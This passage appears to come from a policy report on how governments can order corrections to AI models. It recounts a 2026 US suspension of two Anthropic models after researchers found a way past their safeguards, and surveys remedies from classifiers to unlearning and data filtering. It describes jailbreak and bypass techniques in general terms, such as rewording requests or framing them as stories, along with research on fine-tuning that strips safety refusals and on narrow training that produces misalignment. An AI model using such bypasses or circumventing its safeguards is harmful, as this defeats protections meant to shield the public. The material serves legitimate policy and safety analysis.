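| China's Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | The Cyberspace Administration and other departments | Correction; suspension of the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious | The provider must act "promptly" on illegal content; officials set the deadline for an ordered correction | Penalties under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data; otherwise a warning or public criticism |
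| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | The Minister of Science and ICT | An end to the violation, or the measures needed to correct it | None in the Act | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for disobeying |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Nobody under this Act; the attorney general can sue for a penalty | No change to a model | None for a correction; 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
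| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The attorney general can sue for a penalty | No specific power to have a model changed | None for a correction; 72 hours to report a safety incident | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

China's rules are the only ones in the table that name a technical method. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training the model, and report to the authorities. The provider must do this even if no official has issued an order. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

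The stricter draft of April 2023 gave providers three months to prevent the same kind of content from appearing again, through further training and similar means, which no provider could have guaranteed. The final version dropped a separate fine of up to 100,000 yuan and the deadline for fixing the fault itself, so providers now have more room to use a filter while they work on the model.

The main objection to adopting China's rules elsewhere is the breadth of "illegal content", which includes false information and incitement to violence, but also content that undermines state power or harms the country's image. Providers must therefore retrain a model for criticising the government as well as for encouraging violence. Critics fear this duty because it is effective at correcting models.

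South Korea's Act allows officials to order a correction without going to court, but the fine for refusing is only $20,000. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The Act's safety duties apply to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, whose developers are the companies least likely to be affected by such a small fine. Avoiding bad publicity and staying on good terms with the ministry are probably stronger reasons for them to comply.

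SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework can owe a penalty, so the framework has some legal force. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes the changes and its reasons. The Act's definition of a critical incident also has gaps. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground.

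SB 53 could have brought a penalty, but the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law let a judge order changes, which helps explain why California sued OpenAI under these older laws. The state may still use a breach of SB 53 as evidence of an "unlawful" practice.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have prohibited companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That provision might have let the state keep a dangerous model off the market. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Supporters of the change wanted similar rules in both states so that companies would not have to follow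 two different systems.

### Orders about conduct and orders about answers

Courts, consumer agencies and privacy regulators are good at establishing whether a company misled its customers, collected data without consent or ignored warnings, and they have long experience of ordering companies to stop. They have much less experience of specifying how a model must behave afterwards. The FTC made Everalbum destroy its models but set no standard for the next one. Italy made OpenAI tell people what it did with their data but set no maximum error rate for ChatGPT's statements about them. Bonta argues in his complaint that the state needs more information from OpenAI "to determine appropriate fixes".

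Some litigants ask courts to change a model's answers. In a private suit against OpenAI, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions. She wants an injunction barring the chatbot from providing therapy and producing certain diagnostic-style psychological analyses of people, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If she won, the judge would have to decide how to distinguish therapy from sympathy, how to test for the difference, and what failure rate would put OpenAI in contempt.

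If an order about a company's conduct lacks such details, the company can obey it without fixing the fault. For example, if the FTC had treated GPT-4o's flattery as deceptive marketing, it could have forbidden OpenAI to advertise ChatGPT's advice as impartial, and OpenAI could have complied by changing its advertising without changing the model.

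## The emergency suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to force Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline within hours. It did not go to court first, and it published neither the order nor its reasons. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the action the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

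### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Officials were already uneasy about the Mythos models, which are very good at finding security holes in software. According to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026), officials had considered export controls some weeks earlier because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company access to Mythos, but they held off when Anthropic revoked that access. A source close to Anthropic said the company told the government several times about its plans for Fable 5 and heard no objection.

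That source spoke to Axios, whose *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next two days. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic left them up. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

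In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models but did not describe the bypass or any evidence. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

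The two sides then talked almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1, when Anthropic restored access after Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. The public had been without the model for nearly 19 days, after using it for three.

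### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as goods. BIS can add a control by publishing a rule or by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment, and the government does not publish it. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the breadth of the letter to Anthropic as unprecedented.

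Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, along with a group that includes Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic was unlikely to keep its foreign users by applying for licences.

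Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce used a provision about a short list of countries to restrict nearly all foreigners. Commerce could answer that the provision also covers diversion, since a customer in a friendly country might pass the model's help to a hostile country. But by that reasoning BIS could stop worldwide sales of almost any powerful general-purpose software.

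The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that they need a licence. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

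However, these controls apply to technology that the government has identified through a separate process, which involves several departments and, according to the text on FindLaw, must include a period for public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He was contrasting such letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. His statement does not explain how the government had identified the two models as an emerging technology. Commerce can argue that Congress provided for interim controls because some dangers cannot wait for public comment, but the wording of the law does not clearly allow it to skip identification.

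### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce can require a licence only for the export, re-export or transfer of a controlled item. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, they send a request and receive an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's machines.

For foreigners inside the United States, Lutnick relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Ohio who shows controlled designs to a visiting French colleague legally exports them to France. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, but the order covered many foreign nationals among Anthropic's own researchers.

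*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal framework "facially plausible", meaning that it holds up at first sight. The paper distinguishes three things the government might be treating as the export. One of these, the model weights, fits the law best because the weights are the technology itself. But a control on the weights of a hosted model would affect only the company's foreign employees, and could bar some of the people needed to repair the fault.

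The model's answers could also count as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build controlled hacking software might qualify. If it did, that would justify blocking such answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them.

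Rozenshtein is most doubtful about treating access itself as an export, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to give BIS power over remote access. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS did not then consider cloud computing services to be exports. The vote suggests that Congress thought BIS lacked this power, but it cannot settle what the 2018 Act means.

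The Harvard Law Review essay is more critical. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its source code. Commerce might reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has often warned about this.

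The essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat should not count as a release just because it could be used for distillation. Distillation may well be more dangerous than reverse engineering, because it can transfer abilities in many subjects at once, but danger alone does not turn a service into a release, since the rule depends on what the provider releases. The essay also rejects the theory about answers as a defence of this order, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers might help to develop.

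These objections are strong when applied to ordinary users of Fable 5, but Commerce has a much better case regarding Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. Even there, the administration weakened its position in May 2025 when it rescinded a Biden-era rule that covered the weights of advanced models.

BIS issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, among others. Because chips are physical items that must be shipped, the rule does not have to settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

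### The questions in Congress and the lawsuit

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the fault, and what would persuade him to lift the controls. They wanted answers by June 26.

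In July Kessler answered a few of these points in general terms. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. In an August 3 letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators were still asking for the administration's standards, legal authorities and appeal process. They also asked what authority officials use when they tell a company to modify a model and suggest that an export control may follow if the company does not.

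The courts have not answered the legal question either. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software relied on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the export statute. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which another law protects from some government controls.

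Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the suit had always been about more than one company, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. But it ended without a ruling on the order. Future suspensions could also go unreviewed, because a company that needs its product back within weeks has more to gain from a deal than from a judgment.

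### Why the order reached every user

The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic could not tell which users were American. An internet address suggests where a person is, not their nationality. Many users also reach a model through an employer's account or another firm's product. Greenberg Traurig gives the examples of coding tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents that send requests to a model on an employee's behalf. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of people it had no direct contact with, starting that evening, with criminal penalties for mistakes.

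In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few customers able to vouch for all their staff, although arranging this would have taken more than a few hours. A complete shutdown made it obvious to everyone how disruptive the order was.

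The partial clearance on June 26 avoided the problem of checking users' nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which allowed access for listed organisations "and their foreign national employees". Anthropic had to check only which organisation an account belonged to, which was much easier. This worked for Mythos 5, which had few users from the start. For Fable 5, a list of organisations would have excluded most of the public.

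The shutdown also affected trust in American models. Some European lawmakers called the US government's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. The five senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one Chinese lab under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the order. That rise reflects what investors expected and is weak evidence that customers switched.

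### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's version on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner had shown officials a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government had then imposed the control "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Rozenshtein recounts that Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety.

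Anthropic described a much less serious problem. Amazon's researchers had worded requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the demonstration the company reviewed revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

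Anthropic later tried the same tasks on weaker models and reported that several could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. This is the best evidence on record because other people can repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, but her view fits the company's tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

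The comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report. The same technique might have produced more dangerous output from Fable 5 on harder targets, where weaker models would fail. Officials may have feared this, since one of them told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The government has published no evidence of its own, though it could have supported its case by publishing test results on tasks that only Mythos can do, without revealing the method.

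The two sides also seem to have used different standards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, which asks what a model adds to the means an adversary already has, from a capability-based approach, which treats a dangerous ability as enough by itself to justify action. Anthropic's tests matter a great deal under the first approach but hardly at all under the second. The capability-based approach lets a government act before an ability spreads too widely to be recalled, but nearly every frontier model has some ability that would qualify as dangerous.

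The bypass cannot explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. Others suspected the government was punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

### The repair and its price

A persistent attacker could still get past the new safety classifier, despite its success rate of over 99%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past it, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). In practice the risk should be lower, because Anthropic monitors accounts for misuse and says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

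When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic had already built in a safety margin by setting the safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small error would be less likely to let a harmful one through. It says the reported bypass reached only this margin. Anthropic gave no figure for how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, so outsiders cannot tell how much the repair reduced Fable 5's usefulness.

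CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment casts some doubt on Commerce's decision to restrict Fable 5 while it had the old safeguards, although strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability. The public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

Anthropic also had to make promises about the future. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along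 with staff and computing power for joint research.

These terms go well beyond the fault Amazon reported. They are also less precise than a good settlement would be, because they set no failure rate, test or end date. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the controls. Another provider with a similar fault would not know what repair would satisfy officials.

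Anthropic is drafting a possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. A regulator could adopt such a scale, but companies that sell or host models have an interest in where the threshold for action is set.

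### The episode against the six conditions

The government needed to stop the models and then get the fault repaired. It did much better at the first task.

| Condition | Stopping the models | Repairing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee within reach | Met: an American company | Met |
| Legal authority | Doubtful, and no court has ruled | Doubtful: the letter required licences and did not order a repair |
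| Stated target | Met: no foreign access without a licence | Not met: no published test or failure rate |
| Technical means | Met: access ended in under five hours | Met: one classifier for a hosted model |
| Verification | Met: users could see that the model was gone | Partly met: CAISI tested the safeguards but published no results |
| Consequence for refusal | Met: criminal and civil penalties | Met: the controls would have stayed in place |

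The suspension could take effect quickly because the models were hosted and users had no copies of the weights. The order's weak legal basis made little difference to the result, because Anthropic complied before anyone could test that basis. Refusing would have risked prosecution months before the company's public share offering. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT had also changed the service years before a court ruled on the case.

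The threat also affected companies that had not received a letter. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June executive order, under which they share models with the government voluntarily.

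## How a required change is made to a learned model

Anthropic chose to repair Fable 5 by training a new safety classifier, though the Commerce Department had not told it which method to use. A provider can change a model's behaviour in several other ways, some of which take less than an hour and others months. The choice matters because a remedy that works on a hosted model may be useless once other people have the weights.

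None of these remedies affects copies that people have already downloaded, so the last column of the table covers a new release of the weights, which anyone can alter after downloading it. The times are rough estimates and assume that the provider already understands the fault.

| Remedy | Time needed | Would it last in newly released weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Account and feature limits | Minutes to hours | No, because there are no central accounts |
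| System prompt | Minutes to hours | No, because whoever runs the copy writes the prompt |
| Safety classifier | Minutes to adjust, weeks to train a new one | No, because whoever runs the copy can leave it out |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Only for people who choose the older version |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Not for long, because a little further training can undo it |
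| Editing and unlearning | Days to weeks | Not for long, for the same reason |
| Retraining without certain data | Weeks to months | Longest, though not indefinitely |

To compare them, consider a hosted chatbot that gives users working instructions for making a toxic gas from household products.

### Account limits and system prompts

The provider can act fastest by changing who may use the service and what they may do with it. It can close the accounts of people who asked how to make the gas, or switch off web search if the chatbot found the instructions online. These limits fail when the provider cannot tell users apart, as in June 2026, or when a banned user opens another account.

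One advantage of account limits is that they can vary by user, whereas changes to the weights affect all users alike. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that detailed knowledge of security holes is crucial for defenders but dangerous in other hands. With account limits, a provider can give a poison centre's toxicologists answers that it withholds from the public.

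A developer can write a line in the system prompt within minutes telling the model never to explain the gas. But the model still has the knowledge, and a user may get it by rewording the request or placing it in a made-up story. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls such instructions generally imprecise. They are probably most useful for correcting faults of tone and as a temporary measure while a fuller fix is prepared, as with GPT-4o.

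### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier scores each request or answer for how harmful it seems, and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. The provider can move the threshold in minutes. Training a classifier to recognise a new kind of request takes longer, up to 18 days for Fable 5.

Choosing the threshold is difficult because harmful requests are rare. Suppose the chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are harmful. If the classifier catches 99% of them, 10 get through. If it also blocks 1% of the harmless requests, it wrongly refuses about 100,000 a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the requests it blocks are harmful. The table compares this with a looser and a stricter threshold, again with invented numbers.

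| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests that pass each day | Harmless requests refused each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 50 | 9,999 |
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 99,990 |
| 99.9% | 5% | 1 | 499,950 |

Moving from the loosest threshold to the middle one stops 40 more harmful requests a day, with about 2,250 more wrongful refusals for each harmful request stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the strictest stops only nine more a day, with about 44,000 more wrongful refusals for each. The strictest threshold may still be worthwhile if a single harmful request that gets through could kill people, but hardly for a fault like flattery. A provider can reduce the effect of wrongful refusals on users by passing blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does.

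A classifier's average catch rate can also be misleading. Anthropic distinguishes narrow bypasses, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. A classifier might catch 99% of ordinary harmful requests but almost none from people who know a universal bypass. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5, but it thinks full resistance is probably impossible for any model.

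The provider must also keep examples of what it wants to block, because the classifier has to learn to recognise them. As Bogen and colleagues note, a filter for pictures of Spiderman must have learned what Spiderman looks like. This is a problem if a privacy regulator has ordered the provider to delete the same data.

### Returning to an earlier version

A rollback like OpenAI's in April 2025 works for faults that an update introduced. It would not help with the toxic gas, because the model probably learned the chemistry in its first stage of training, so every earlier version would contain it too.

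A rollback also undoes everything else the provider has changed since, including repairs to other faults. If the provider waits too long, the fault may have spread through several versions, as OpenAI's goblins did. To keep rollback available, a regulator would have to require providers to save earlier versions and their test results before anything goes wrong.

### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune the chatbot, the provider would train it further on examples that pair requests for the gas with refusals. The provider would also include harmless chemistry questions with good answers, so that the model did not learn to refuse everything. Fine-tuning suits faults in a model's tone or usual behavior.

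Fine-tuning is much less effective at removing an ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports the argument that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Further training can remove the wrapper even if nobody intends it. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), researchers trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless instructions. Within five training steps, the models became much less likely to refuse harmful requests designed to trick them. As few as 100 examples could have this effect.

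Both models date from 2023, so the exact numbers may not apply to newer ones. But companies routinely fine-tune models for their own work, and a hospital could weaken a correction just by training its copy on discharge letters.

Fine-tuning can also create new faults, as Betley and colleagues found when they trained models on insecure code. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends their finding to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that handles both images and text. After training on a narrow set of harmful examples, the model scored about 71 for misalignment in tests with images, but 41 in tests with text alone. The model was still substantially damaged when 10% of the training data was harmful.

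The researchers then tried to repair the model in two ways, by fine-tuning it on harmless examples and by adjusting its internal signals while it ran. Both considerably reduced the harmful behaviour, but neither eliminated it. A regulator that tested such a repair only in text could miss much of the behaviour that remained.

### Editing and unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a trained model lose particular knowledge without training it again from the start. The developer collects a "forget set", here texts about the gas, and a "retain set" of ordinary texts. Training normally reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. A method called gradient difference reverses this for the forget set by minimising:

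L = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

The model gets worse at predicting texts about the gas, while the second term preserves its other abilities. A smaller α makes the forgetting stronger but damages those other abilities more. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's internal signals when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Model editing is more targeted. Developers look for the parts of the network that contribute most to a fact and alter or silence them, though Barez and colleagues note that these parts are hard to find.

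Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning methods remove knowledge or only hide it. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning, U(θ), contain no information about Y, the correct answer to a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Formally, this condition is I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

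Nobody can readily measure whether unlearning has removed facts from a large model, so Deeb and Roger used an attack to test for it. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, using facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. Their main results covered only settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by at most 5%. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove and tested it on 157 others. Because the facts reveal so little about one another, this retraining could not have restored the 157 if unlearning had removed them.

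The model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Even perfect removal would not have brought this figure to zero, because a model that guesses among four options still gets a quarter of the answers right. But 88% is far above what guessing would produce, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

The results were better for random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, accuracy recovered to less than 35% of the original level. A provider may therefore be able to remove something it added late in training, although this result comes from only one set of facts. Passing the test would not prove removal, because a model could still contain facts that this attack does not reveal. The test also does not work for skills such as programming,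 which are hard to divide into independent facts.

Work published in 2026 has mostly confirmed that unlearning hides knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that restored a model's score on hazardous biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing any weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that harmless training on unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning, for reasons still poorly understood. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests thirteen methods on agents, points out that weight-changing methods rely on question-and-answer tests to show what knowledge remains. It is doubtful that such tests show this for an agent, which might use knowledge in its actions without ever stating it.

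Hiding the knowledge may be enough for a hosted model, because users cannot retrain the weights unless the provider sells that service. With an open-weight model, anyone with modest equipment can try to recover the knowledge by retraining.

Unlearning can also remove too much. If it removes a chatbot's information about which products create a dangerous gas when mixed, the chatbot cannot warn someone who is about to mix them. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem in security, where a model that has lost information about vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. They consider unlearning most promising for privacy, where the target is a specific piece of data rather than a broad ability.

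Damage can build up if unlearning requests arrive one after another, because each round starts from an already weakened model. If every round reduced performance by 0.5%, the model would retain only about 61% of its original performance after 100 rounds. Handling many requests together might reduce the loss, but people would wait longer for their data to be removed.

### Retraining without certain data

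The surest way to keep data from influencing a model is to train a new one without it. Researchers often call this the gold standard of unlearning, but Bogen and colleagues put the term in quotation marks because retraining guarantees nothing about the model's answers. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It could still draw something resembling Mickey Mouse, because the data included personal photos from places like Disney World. A chatbot could likewise use school chemistry to work out how to make a toxic gas.

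Retraining is still the most durable remedy for unwanted knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Some were trained on all the data, and others only on what remained after a filter removed documents it had linked to biological threats. The filter began with a simple keyword search. In one version, a small classifier then rechecked part of what the search had flagged, which took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The keyword search alone discarded about 8% of documents, many of them presumably harmless.

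The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

This protection has limits. The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined group could continue training. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training texts may be harder to obtain than computing power. The set of relatively harmless texts and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions if someone supplied the relevant passage, as a search tool might. None of the defences they tried withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

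Filtering is also less suitable for changing behaviour than for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts because they come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any particular knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Retraining GPT-4o without some set of documents would probably have been a slow and poor way to correct its flattery.

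More precise filtering may reduce the side effects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as it did after unlearning with RMU. The method became more effective as models grew, but the experiment did not test models near the size of the largest open ones, which have more than a thousand times as many weights.

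Developers of biological models already rely on filtering their training data. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers had not yet tested how well this protection resists tampering in such models.

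Other researchers are trying to build the means of correction into training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines knowledge of a chosen subject to a designated part of the network, which the developer can then remove. The method separated unwanted from wanted knowledge better than filtering did, but made training less efficient. *DETER* (2026) explores using dangerous texts during training to make the model harder to retrain on them later. Both methods require the developer to choose the subject while the model is still in training, so neither would help with a fault that nobody foresaw.

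The Chinese company Moonshot tried removing data on a much larger scale in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%, failing twice as many. The released version still solved far more than the previous model, K3, which solved 33.3%.

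A modest reduction is not surprising, because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro by training K3 much further, so the cuts presumably left in place what K3 had already learned. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's rival open model, so anyone who wanted a slightly better hacking tool could download that instead. If a government had ordered Moonshot to remove cyberattack material from the new training, the company could have complied fully and still released a model more than twice as good at hacking as the last one.

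### One order written three ways

An order can name a method, a measurable result or a general duty. For the toxic gas, the three versions might read:

- Within 30 days, use unlearning to remove instructions for making the gas from the model's weights.
- Within 30 days, ensure that the service gives usable instructions for no more than 1 in 1,000 test requests.
- Take reasonable steps to prevent the service from helping people make the gas.

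If an order names a method, compliance is easy to recognise because the regulator can check the provider's records. But the provider could carry out the unlearning and still leave most of the knowledge in the weights, as Deeb and Roger's results suggest. The chatbot might also still find the instructions through web search. And if a better method appeared a month later, the order would not require the provider to use it.

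An order that specifies the method of correction makes more sense when the use of the data is itself unlawful, as in the FTC's deletion orders, because filtering the answers would leave the model trained on that data in place.

Specifying a result lets the provider's engineers choose which layer to change. However, the provider could satisfy the version above by refusing every question about household chemicals, including one from a parent whose child has just swallowed some. The order therefore also needs to limit refusals, for example to no more than 1 in 200 harmless questions about chemicals.

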